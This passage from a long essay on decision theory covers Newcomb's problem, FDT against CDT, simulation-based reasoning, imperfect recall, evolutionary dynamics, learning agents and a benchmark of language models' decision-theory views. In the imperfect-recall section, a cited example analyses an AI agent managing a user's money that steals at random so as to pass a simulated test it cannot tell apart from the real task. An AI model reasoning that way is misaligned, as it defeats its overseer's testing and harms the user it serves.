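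To get from the best policy to the act, they also need the premise that an agent should choose from the standpoint from which the policy was best. Meacham considers the natural objection that people should do what seems reasonable by their current probabilities, not their initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. He thinks we should accept cohesive decision theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theory is confused. But many people's intuitions favour the best plan when they think about the hitchhiker and oppose it when they think about Bomb. Meacham himself, who does not fully endorse the theory, finds it counterintuitive to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible.

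### What it costs to refuse the step

If a good disposition does not make the acts it leads to rational, rational people will sometimes end up worse off because they are rational. Gauthier thought it an advantage of his view that it mostly avoided this result. Parfit didn't see why a theory should avoid it. If somebody rewarded us for reasoning badly about what is true, our reasoning would still be bad, and he thought that rewarding an irrational act likewise would not make it rational.

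The comparison is less comforting when nobody is rewarding irrationality. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne devised a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gains a little by accepting each one. She therefore accepts them all and, as she could have foreseen, ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

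Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself. If she could, she would accept some finite number of pieces and stay in the garden. Their defense relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because it amounts to saying that Eve would be all right in some other situation. Greene compares it to excusing a causal theorist's losses because a more charming person could have persuaded the predictor.

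Another problem is that nobody can always act rationally. Someone who makes the best choice on every other occasion has failed to acquire the dispositions that would have served her best, but if she had acquired them, she would later have acted against her interests. Parfit accepts this too, but it puts an adviser in an awkward position. If the hitchhiker telephones from the cash machine, an adviser who agrees with Parfit has to tell her to keep the money, and has to be glad that the driver didn't expect her to follow such advice.

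### Which agent to build

In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the discussion turned to why academic philosophers had not taken up the institute's decision theory. A commenter sympathetic to CDT suggested that the two groups were doing different things. Philosophers who defend CDT mean that an act is rational only if it can be expected to have the best effects. They don't conclude that we should build machines that choose by this rule, since building a different machine may have better effects.

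The commenter then stated a rival criterion, under which an act is rational only if an agent would choose it using the decision procedure that yields the most expected value when she follows it all her life. CDT and this criterion differ on whether to take the $1,000 from beside a full box, but both seem to recommend building an AI system that would leave it there.

A defender of FDT rejected this division, arguing that the same thing makes a decision good in a brain and in a machine, and that the institute's researchers also care mainly about the criterion. The defender also objected that CDT recommends replacing itself. The commenter agreed that CDT is "self-effacing" in this way, but thought it worse for a theory to recommend acts that will definitely make things worse, a complaint close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. The defender replied that a general policy of avoiding such acts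 itself makes things worse. Both were right, and the commenter admitted having only an intuition about which fault mattered more. Another participant wondered whether anything was left to argue about. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system has all of a short list of attractive properties, and perhaps no criterion of rational choice has all the properties we want either.

The two criteria disagree about what to build when the predictor has already made her forecast, as they did for the causal theorist who rewrote her own rule. If the predictor studied a designer last year and either filled an opaque box for the designer's future machine or left it empty, CDT recommends building a machine that takes both boxes, while FDT recommends one that takes only the opaque box. Later in the exchange, the commenter also came to doubt that the theories would always agree about design.

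The July 2026 post treats each of us as the agent to be built. Its author says that making the "great commitment", as the man who took Left had done, is good by definition and leads to the same acts as FDT. The first claim is too strong by a causal calculation, because a resolution made today can't influence earlier forecasts. The author replies in a note that nobody has yet predicted a human in enough detail for those forecasts to matter. That is probably true, so the exception makes little practical difference for people.

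Under the proposal, leaving the $1,000 is irrational, as Parfit holds, but the agent should still do it, as FDT recommends. But someone who has made no commitment can still see a full box. The critics will advise her to take the $1,000 and the defenders will advise her to leave it, so they disagree about what she should do as well as about the word "rational".

A person's beliefs about which acts are rational may affect which dispositions she can acquire. Gauthier claimed that people who thought retaliation irrational could not sincerely intend it. Parfit thought this too strong, since they might use drugs or hypnosis to make themselves intend it, but he allowed that it could be harder to become disposed to do something one believes to be irrational. A designer can program a machine to leave the $1,000 even if she thinks that is irrational. But a person who agrees with the critics has to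 make herself disposed to leave it while believing that she shouldn't, and a good predictor may notice if she fails.

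## Can an agent that updates arrive at the same plan?

The best plan differs from the best act only if the agent knows which situation she is in. But a predictor might forecast her choice by simulating her, and the simulated person would also believe she was standing in front of the boxes. An agent who can't tell whether she is the simulation could perhaps follow CDT, update on everything she sees, and still carry out the best plan.

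### The agent as her own simulation

Suppose that in ordinary Newcomb's problem the predictor runs one perfect simulation of the agent, and fills box B if the simulation takes one box. The agent gives a probability of one half to being the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If she is the real agent, the contents are settled and one-boxing costs her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate the advantage of one-boxing as

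0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Every step of this reasoning is causal. A causal theorist would one-box if she thought the probability that she was the simulation was above 1 in 1,001, because one-boxing would then have the higher expected payoff.

Whether she should have any doubt depends on how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nobody could predict people's choices almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts. If functionalism is right, and consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell itself from the original. CDT then recommends one box. But a predictor could instead sort people into categories and record how each category tends to choose. This method could be accurate enough to make CDT and EDT disagree, and it creates no simulated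 person she might be. Neal thinks she should then take both boxes.

Cooper and colleagues are more liberal about what counts as a copy. They suggest that if an agent believes something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, even if the predictor isn't simulating her.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists had already studied an agent who doesn't know which of her own choices she is making. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and if he misses both he will spend the night in a motel (1). The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other, so his plan has to treat both the same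 way.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising separately at each junction. If he continues with probability p, his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this plan and comes to a junction. If he made the trip on many nights, he would reach the first junction every night and the second on two nights out of three, so three fifths of the junctions he reached would be first ones. He therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Exiting is worth

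3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

If he continues at the first junction, he will come to the second and follow his plan there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan, even though he has updated on being at a junction.

This calculation assumes that his choice now doesn't affect his choice at the other junction. If he thinks that any new probability he picks will apply at both, he will want to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only plan he would then never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only 1.19 when evaluated beforehand. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning appealing and neither universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver's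 considerations differ between the bar and the road, but that there is no paradox. A causal theorist, at least, has a principled reason to treat the choice at the other junction as fixed, since turning at one junction doesn't cause the driver to turn at the other.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) applies the same model to an AI agent that manages a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3. The user first tests the agent once in a simulation that it can't distinguish from the real task, and gives it no money if it steals in the test. The agent's best plan is to steal with probability 1/4, which has an expected value of 9/8. An agent that updates while following this plan would assign probability 4/7 to being in the test. Stealing and investing would then each be worth 9/7 to it, so it would also have no reason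 to depart from the plan.

### Dividing credence between copies

The driver's 3/5 comes from a disputed rule. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the dispute with their 75% accurate predictor. Beforehand, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. They suppose that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the million three times out of four. The agent makes her choice once on heads and twice on tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, an experimenter wakes a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and erases her memory in between.

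According to "halfing", the agent learns nothing about the coin from facing the choice, because she would face it either way. She still gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, so her chance of being the simulation is 1/4. According to "thirding", she should count the copies she expects to exist. She is then equally likely to be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails or the simulation after tails, so her chance of being the simulation is 1/3. For a causal theorist, one-boxing is better by $249,250 if she halves and by about $332,667 if she thirds.

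With a smaller prize, thirding and halving can lead to different choices. If box B could hold only $2,500, one-boxing would be worth $1,875 beforehand and two-boxing $1,625. A causal theorist who thirds would favour one-boxing by $167, but one who halves would favour two-boxing by $125. Thirding agrees with the plan because it weights each kind of copy by the number the agent expects to exist, and the calculation made beforehand weights the effects of her choices in the same way.

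A driver who halves would also abandon his plan. He assigns a probability of 2/3 to being at the first junction, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, and he no longer wants to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that halving can also make a bettor lose money. Suppose she acts once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell these occasions apart. Each time, she can accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she halves, she always accepts, which beforehand gives her an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

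These results count against combining halving with CDT, but halving works better with EDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two standard combinations, thirding with CDT and a form of halving with EDT. An evidential driver takes his choice at this junction as evidence of his choice at the other. Halving leaves the probability of each complete trip the same as it was in the bar, so he again maximises 4p − 3p² and chooses p = 2/3.

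### When suitable beliefs exist

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends beyond exact copies. Let F(p) be the probability that a predictor fills the box for an agent who one-boxes with probability p. A predictor that runs several simulations sees several acts, each drawn independently from the agent's policy, and applies a rule to them. Cooper and colleagues prove that such simulations can produce F if and only if the probability of each of the predictor's acts is a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts. When this condition holds, a causal theorist who thirds can follow the best plan.

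Some forecasts fail this test. One example is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), under which the predictor is certain to fill the box for an agent who tosses a fair coin and certain to leave it empty for one who has settled on either act. No number of simulations could produce this forecast, because all the simulated coin-tossers might happen to take one box, and the predictor couldn't then distinguish them from a settled one-boxer.

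If F is continuous, enough simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. Cooper and colleagues also propose a rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which needs no simulations. It requires F to be differentiable, which means roughly that F has no jumps or corners. The agent gives more credence to being some part of the world the more sharply that part responds to small changes in her policy.

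In their sense, CDT allows a policy if an agent who expects to follow it could not raise their causal expected utility by acting differently just this once. They prove that, under their rule, CDT allows a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value. The best policy always meets this condition, so CDT allows it.

This is an impressive result, but the beliefs it requires are strange. An agent whose predictor only looks up her category in a table has to give some probability to being that predictor. Infinitely many sets of credences satisfy the rule, and no fact about the world determines which one she should hold. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. They insist that the beliefs can't depend on the agent's utilities, so she can't decide that she is a simulation just because believing it would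 benefit her. But she can't form these beliefs until she knows how the forecast varies with her policy. A causal theorist who thinks this correlation is irrelevant to her choice has been given no separate reason to hold them.

No reasonable rule works for every discontinuous F. To prove this, Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that poisons an agent's wine if there is any chance, however small, that she will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to her, leaving it is worth 0 and poison is worth −100, so the best plan is never to drink. The proof assumes that she gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising, so if she expects never to drink, she is sure that the wine is good. If she is the real agent, drinking gains her 1. If she is the predictor's copy of her, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. She therefore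 prefers to drink as long as she gives some credence to being the real agent.

The copies must also be able to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and a predictor puts $3 in whichever box her simulation didn't choose. If she and the simulation toss separate coins, she finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If they always choose the same box, she never finds it, so the best plan is to open neither. But if she expects to open neither, she thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so she will pay $1 to open one.

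### Bad plans that CDT also allows

Even where the theorems apply, they show only that the best policy is among those that CDT allows. Cooper and colleagues give an example with twin bank robbers, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that each time, Theodora will act as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6.

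If Dorothea is a thirder, she assigns a probability of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. CDT then allows her three policies. She can cooperate about 88% of the time, which is the best plan and worth about 2.19 beforehand. She can always defect, which is worth 2.08. Or she can cooperate about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst plan. If she expects to follow this last plan, cooperating and defecting look equally good to her, so she has no reason to change.

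But CDT considers one change at a time, so it can stop at a plan that no single change would improve, even when a better plan exists. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding the best plan in problems with forgetful agents is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem. They therefore compute policies that CDT allows, which are much easier to find. If CDT always led to the best plan, there would be no such difference in difficulty.

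### Agents who have already looked

In ordinary Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative, so updating can't do much harm. Cases are harder when she has seen the million, the bomb or the coin. Cooper and colleagues extend their result to these cases in an appendix, applying their rule to each observation separately while holding the agent's responses to the others fixed. If the forecast varies smoothly, the best policy is again among those CDT allows. But the result requires that an agent who sees a full box can give some credence to being the predictor or its simulation, even though neither has a real full box in front of it.

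This works in transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent's response to an imaginary full box 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes it 99% accurate. An agent who expects to one-box and sees a full box assigns a probability of just under one half to being the simulation. One-boxing is better by $999,000 if she is the simulation and worse by $1,000 if she isn't, so its expected advantage is about $496,000. One-boxing is also the only response to a full box that CDT allows here.

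The same reasoning can support paying in counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, Omega might simulate the agent being told that it landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" is then as likely to be the simulation as the real person, and paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, as it was before the toss. But Omega would have told the simulation something false, and Nesov stipulated that the agent knows Omega is completely honest. If that honesty extends to simulations, an agent who hears "tails" knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will gain her nothing.

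In Bomb, the approach doesn't settle which box to take. Suppose the predictor shows its simulation a bomb, and that burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. An agent who expects to take Right thinks the chance that she is the simulation is about one half. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation but kill her if she isn't, so she takes Right. An agent who expects to take Left is almost certain that she is the simulation, because real people with her policy hardly ever see a bomb. If she took Right in the simulation, the predictor would put a bomb in front of a real person who would take Left and burn, so she takes Left. CDT allows both policies, and also allows her to choose by tossing a very nearly fair coin, which is the worst plan of all, with an expected cost of about $2.5 million beforehand. A causal theorist can therefore allow for the possibility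 that she is a simulation, reason correctly, and still pay the $100.

### A simulation with selfish values

All these calculations assume that the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. In the framework Cooper and colleagues use, utility depends only on the final outcome, so the agent doesn't care which copy she is.

But as Wei Dai pointed out about Bomb, a selfish simulation has no reason to save somebody else $100. So even if the simulation also sees a bomb, a selfish agent can take Right, no matter how likely she thinks she is to be the simulation.

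The same objection applies to the $499,500 in ordinary Newcomb's problem. A selfish agent counts only the case in which she is real, where taking both boxes gains her $1,000. A little concern for the original would change her choice. If she assigns probability one half to being the simulation, she should take one box as long as she values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. In counterfactual mugging, she would have to value it at more than one cent. Many people would probably care that much about somebody with all their memories, but they would then be acting partly for another person's benefit, which neither problem originally required.

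One reader suggested that a selfish person who has seen the bomb could adopt UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only copies of herself who have also seen a bomb. UDT would then recommend Right. The reply was that she would no longer be selfish in the ordinary sense, and might want to think for much longer before changing her values.

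## Do evolution and learning favour agents who follow the best plan?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a difficulty for his own case against FDT. Newcomb's problem is artificial, but our ancestors faced threats and chances to cooperate throughout our evolutionary history, and people who refuse to give in to threats and who keep bargains often seem to gain by it. One might therefore expect evolution to have favoured the choices he calls irrational. Trial-and-error learning could have the same effect on a single agent. If both processes produce agents who follow the best plan, defenders of FDT have evidence that doesn't come from intuitions about strange cases.

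### Payers and refusers among blackmailers

Suppose a large population consists of people who pay blackmailers and people who refuse, and children inherit their parent's type. Each person starts with $1,000,000 and has children in proportion to the money they have left. In every generation, a blackmailer considers each person once. As in mechanical blackmail, she threatens every payer, but threatens a refuser only if she mistakes him for a payer. A payer loses $1,000, while a threatened refuser loses everything and so has no children. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, payers keep $999,000 each and refusers keep $999,100 on average.

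Biologists often model this sort of competition with the replicator equation. If x is the refusers' share of the population in one generation, their share in the next is

x′ = x × F(refuse) / [ x × F(refuse) + (1 − x) × F(pay) ]

where F is the average payoff of each type. The ratio of refusers to payers therefore grows by a factor of 999,100/999,000, or about 0.01%, in each generation. At that rate refusers need about 92,000 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. If the blackmailer never made mistakes, they would need about 9,200. With an error rate of 0.11%, refusers would keep only $998,900 on average and would die out. The dividing line is the 0.1% threshold from the original case.

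Selection favours the same policy as the ex ante standpoint here because F averages over everyone of a type, including all the refusers whom the blackmailer left alone. The refusers who received a letter and left no children are also included, but they are only 90 in every 100,000. F is calculated in the same way as the value of a policy, with frequencies in place of probabilities.

Selection would favour even the policy of taking Left in Bomb. If ten billion people with that policy faced the boxes in each of ten billion generations, they would make 10²⁰ choices, and the chance that the predictor's mistakes would kill even one of them is about one in 10,000. People with the policy of taking Right would lose $100 nearly every time.

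The refusers' advantage lasts only while there are blackmailers. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, publication also costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. With an error rate of 0.09%, she makes $1,000 from each payer and loses an average of $900 on each refuser, so blackmail stops being profitable once refusers make up more than about 53% of the population. If blackmailers also become rarer when they lose money, blackmail eventually dies out, and the remaining payers then do as well as the refusers.

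### Pride instead of a new decision theory

Schwarz raises this question and answers it by pointing out that selection acts on what people do, whatever their reasons. Changing what an agent cares about can get her to refuse blackmail or cooperate with her twin even if she follows CDT.

In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one of them cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, their sentences total two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. She therefore never does worse by staying silent, and she doesn't need to consider whether their choices are linked.

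Pride can do the same for a victim of blackmail, if he would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than give in. With the figures above, giving in has to hurt him more than losing $999,000 would. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued more generally that emotions such as anger and guilt commit people to acts against their narrow interests at the time, and that people can profit from these emotions if others recognise them. Schwarz recommends Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for similar accounts. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

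So people's refusal of threats is poor evidence that evolution has made them functional decision theorists. Proud people and functional agents behave differently when a threat doesn't depend on a forecast. If some threats come from thugs who threaten everybody, a functional agent pays the thugs, because refusing wouldn't have kept them away, while a proud man refuses and loses everything. Even if all the other blackmailers predict perfectly, proud people do better than payers only if thugs make fewer than one in a thousand of the approaches. Functional agents do at least as well as either group whatever the proportion of thugs. But evolution may produce an emotion like pride much more easily than an ability to reason about who is predicting whom, and the emotion may be easier for a blackmailer to see.

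If blackmailers can't tell the types apart and threaten everybody, refusers die out at once. A third type, the bluffer, looks exactly like a refuser but pays if someone threatens her. Blackmailers threaten her only 0.09% of the time, and she then loses $1,000, so her average loss is 90 cents, compared with $900 for a refuser. Bluffers would therefore spread at the expense of both refusers and payers until blackmailers learned to recognise them. The predictor stories exclude bluffers by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what the agent will really do, but in a real population, selection favours sincere refusal only to the extent that it is hard to fake.

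### Correlated encounters

Two people can also affect each other's success without either making a forecast, if similar people tend to meet. Skyrms introduced this topic into the debate between decision theories with *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, published in 1994, and continued it in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, gives a short version. Suppose pairs of individuals play a game, and U(B, A) is the number of offspring that someone with strategy B has after meeting someone with strategy A. If individuals pair up at random, the average success of strategy B is

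F(B) = Σ P(A) × U(B, A)

where the sum runs over the strategies that a partner might have. If some strategies are more likely than others to meet their own kind, it becomes

F(B) = Σ P(A | B) × U(B, A)

The first formula resembles the statistician Leonard Savage's formula for expected utility, and the second resembles the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the book that gave EDT its standard form.

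Skyrms uses the second formula to derive a rule named after the biologist William Hamilton. Suppose cooperating costs the cooperator c offspring and gives her partner b more. Defectors gain b whenever they meet a cooperator and pay nothing. Cooperators then do better on average than defectors if

[ P(C | C) − P(C | D) ] × b > c

where C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. The bracket measures how much more often cooperators meet cooperators than defectors do. In Hamilton's example, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2, so cooperation spreads if the bracket is above one half. Siblings are exactly on the line when the gene for cooperation is rare and dominant, because a cooperator's sibling then has an even chance of carrying it.

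As Hamilton noted, the reason for the correlation makes no difference. Altruists may be relatives, or may recognise each other, or the gene for altruism may also affect where its carriers like to live. The last possibility separates selection from FDT. Suppose half of a population cooperates, and the gene that makes them cooperate also makes them like shade. As a result 90% of the cooperators and 10% of the defectors live in the shade, and the rest live in the sun. Everyone meets neighbours at random, and two defectors who meet have 2 offspring each. With Hamilton's cost and benefit, the average numbers of offspring are:

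| | In the shade | In the sun | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Defectors | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.36 |

Cooperators do worse than defectors in each place but better overall, which is Simpson's paradox again. Someone who knows where she lives has one more offspring on average if she defects. CDT recommends defecting, and so does EDT, because her choice is no longer evidence about her neighbours. FDT does too, if her neighbours' behaviour comes from a gene and not from reasoning like hers. Yet cooperators are spreading. Of the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues compared, only EDT without updating reliably recommends cooperating here. So even when selection goes against CDT, it doesn't favour FDT as such.

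The cooperators in this example are also vulnerable to their equivalent of the bluffer. A mutant who liked shade but defected would average 3.64 offspring and displace them.

Skyrms concludes that "the real players are the strategies", since strategies persist while individuals do not. This explains why selection seems to favour strategies that do best ex ante. An individual can learn that she lives in the shade or that a blackmailer has written to her, but a strategy has carriers in all of these situations, and its success depends on how all its carriers do.

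In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match players with predictors who can observe the players' types. Some players, the "backtrackers", take their predictability into account when they calculate expected utilities, and so take one box. The others ignore it and take both. Given that predictors can see the types, evolution favours the backtrackers.

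Albert and Heiner stress that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A causal theorist can accept it, because a player's type causes the forecast, just as the rule an agent wrote on Tuesday affected Wednesday's scan.

### When everyone has the same luck

The blackmailer's mistakes affect different refusers in every generation, so in a large population they affect about the same fraction of refusers each time. A type's average payoff then determines how fast it grows, unless one event affects everybody at once.

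Suppose Omega visits a population once every generation with a high-stakes version of counterfactual mugging. On tails, it asks for 60% of each person's wealth. On heads, it doubles the wealth of everyone who would have paid on tails. People have children in proportion to their wealth, and refusers replace themselves. Before the toss, a payer can expect 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2 times as many children as a refuser.

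If Omega tosses a separate coin for each person, the payers grow by about 20% per generation. If it tosses a single coin for everyone, their numbers double on heads and fall to 40% on tails. One head and one tail therefore leave them with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as many as they started with, and after twenty generations with ten heads and ten tails, only about 11% of their original number remain. The *expected* number of payers grows by a factor of 38 over those twenty generations, but almost all of this comes from unlikely histories with many more heads than tails. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of each generation's multiplier, which is negative here, so refusers almost certainly take over.

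Nesov's original stakes are too small to have this effect on people who are reasonably well off. Someone with $1,000,000 would end up with 1.01 times as much on heads and 0.9999 times as much on tails, so payers would still spread even if they all shared one coin.

A defender of the best plan could make it match what evolution favours by measuring utility as the logarithm of wealth. The best plan before the high-stakes toss is then to refuse. But on that measure people should also refuse when each has her own coin, and in that population payers spread. An individual faces the same odds and the same payments in both populations. Whether her neighbours share her coin determines which type survives, but it is hard to see why it should affect what is rational for her.

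### What a learner gives the credit to

Skyrms notes in a Tanner lecture that evolutionary dynamics need not have a genetic basis and may also model cultural evolution or social learning. A single agent who learns from experience also comes to repeat what has worked in the past, but what she ends up doing depends on whether she credits good outcomes to her acts or to her policies.

Suppose a program plays transparent Newcomb thousands of times against a 99% accurate predictor who always knows its current policy. The program records the average earnings from each act after each observation. It usually picks the act with the higher average, but occasionally tries the other. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so the program learns to take both in either case. Box B is then rarely full, and the program's earnings drop from as much as $990,000 a round to about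 $11,000. Its records give it no reason to stop taking both boxes, because they don't include how often box B is full under each policy.

A second program tries each of the four policies for a thousand rounds and compares the totals. It quickly learns to take only box B when B is full, which is worth about $979,000 more per round. But it is very slow to learn what to do about an empty box. Taking both boxes when B is empty is worth only $10 more per round than always taking only B, while luck makes the winnings in a single round vary by about $100,000. The program would need hundreds of millions of rounds to detect the difference reliably. The first program learns it after a few empty boxes because it credits single acts, which is efficient in this separable part of the problem but disastrous when B is full.

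Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove general results about programs of the first kind. They begin with a realistic example in which a company tests its self-driving cars by choosing at random each day whether they drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which day is which, and careful driving gets better results. The company then makes all its cars drive carefully. Once people know this, they cut the cars off, and the journeys take much longer than they did in the test.

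Bell and colleagues call a problem like this a Newcomblike decision process. In an ordinary decision process, the agent's reward and next situation depend on its present situation and its act. In a Newcomblike process, they can also depend directly on its policy π, which may be random. For each act a in a situation s, the learner estimates q(a | s), the reward it can expect if it performs a now and follows π afterwards. A policy is "strongly ratifiable" if every act it ever selects has the highest q available, given that the agent has that policy.

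Their first main theorem concerns learners whose estimates become accurate and who eventually pick the act with the highest estimate almost every time. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps encountering.

In their version of ordinary Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 and the other holds 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p if the agent's policy is to one-box with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so a learner with any fixed policy finds that two-boxing pays more. Two-boxing every time is the only strongly ratifiable policy. But the policy as a whole earns

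p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is 10 if the agent always one-boxes and 5 if it always two-boxes. The only policy on which the learner can settle is the worst one available.

The theorem also covers the first program in transparent Newcomb. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in either situation, whatever the policy, so no policy that sometimes takes one box is strongly ratifiable. But Bell and colleagues show that a learner that experiments very little may settle on any policy whose chosen acts are equally good, even if some untried act would be better. A program that took one box the first time it saw the box full, and never tried taking both, could go on one-boxing forever because it would never discover the extra $1,000.

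Learning from single acts can sometimes lead to the best plan. In a variant of Death in Damascus, meeting Death is less bad in Aleppo than in Damascus, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. This is also the only ratifiable policy, and programs that reduced their experimenting slowly enough reliably found it. In other problems, learners may never settle. Bell and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, and no policy does better. But a learner that always plays rock finds that paper would win, so it changes to paper and later to scissors, and in the experiments the learners kept switching.

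How the predictor works also matters. In the usual story she forecasts the act itself, and the agent can't surprise her by randomising. Bell and colleagues observe that this version is an ordinary decision process. If the predictor is accurate, one-boxing earns the learner far more on average, so it learns to one-box. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already reported that unmodified learning algorithms reach the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. A learner that credits acts can therefore one-box when the box is opaque and two-box when it is transparent, as an agent who follows EDT does.

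According to Bell and colleagues, a program that assigns values to whole policies usually learns the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, also build an agent that scores policies. They put $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, and the agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the correct threshold for these payoffs. The agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this tests how it chooses and not how well it learns.

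Its method of updating is more interesting for the debate over standpoints. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps their expected value as a fixed sum and adds it to the value of the histories that remain. In counterfactual mugging, an agent using this rule with the ordinary prior would lower the value of paying by $50 after hearing "tails", but keep the $5,000 that the heads branch contributed. Paying would still be worth $4,950, and refusing would be worth nothing. The agent updates after every observation without changing its ranking of the policies. This gives programmers a practical way to build an agent that follows the best plan, but they have to decide beforehand that the heads branch should still count.

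### What language models say, and what training does to it

Language models learn partly from human writing and partly from rewards, and researchers have begun to measure their views on these problems. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a benchmark, DTBench. Researchers at Redwood Research built it, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. It has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about the model's own attitudes, such as whether one should one-box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one of the questions with a correct answer. Alice is about to face transparent Newcomb, and the model has to say whether she should buy a sleep mask. The mask would serve as the blindfold that an evidential theorist would pay for.

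In tests from 2026, models that did better on the questions with correct answers also tended to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's, with a correlation of about 0.8. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, each chose FDT all 100 times. These results are hard to interpret. Most of the attitude questions don't separate EDT from FDT, so they don't show which standpoint a model would take after seeing a full box. The models' training data also includes a lot of writing in favour of one-boxing. Fable 5 took both boxes under one test's standard wording, but only one when told to ignore what philosophers think.

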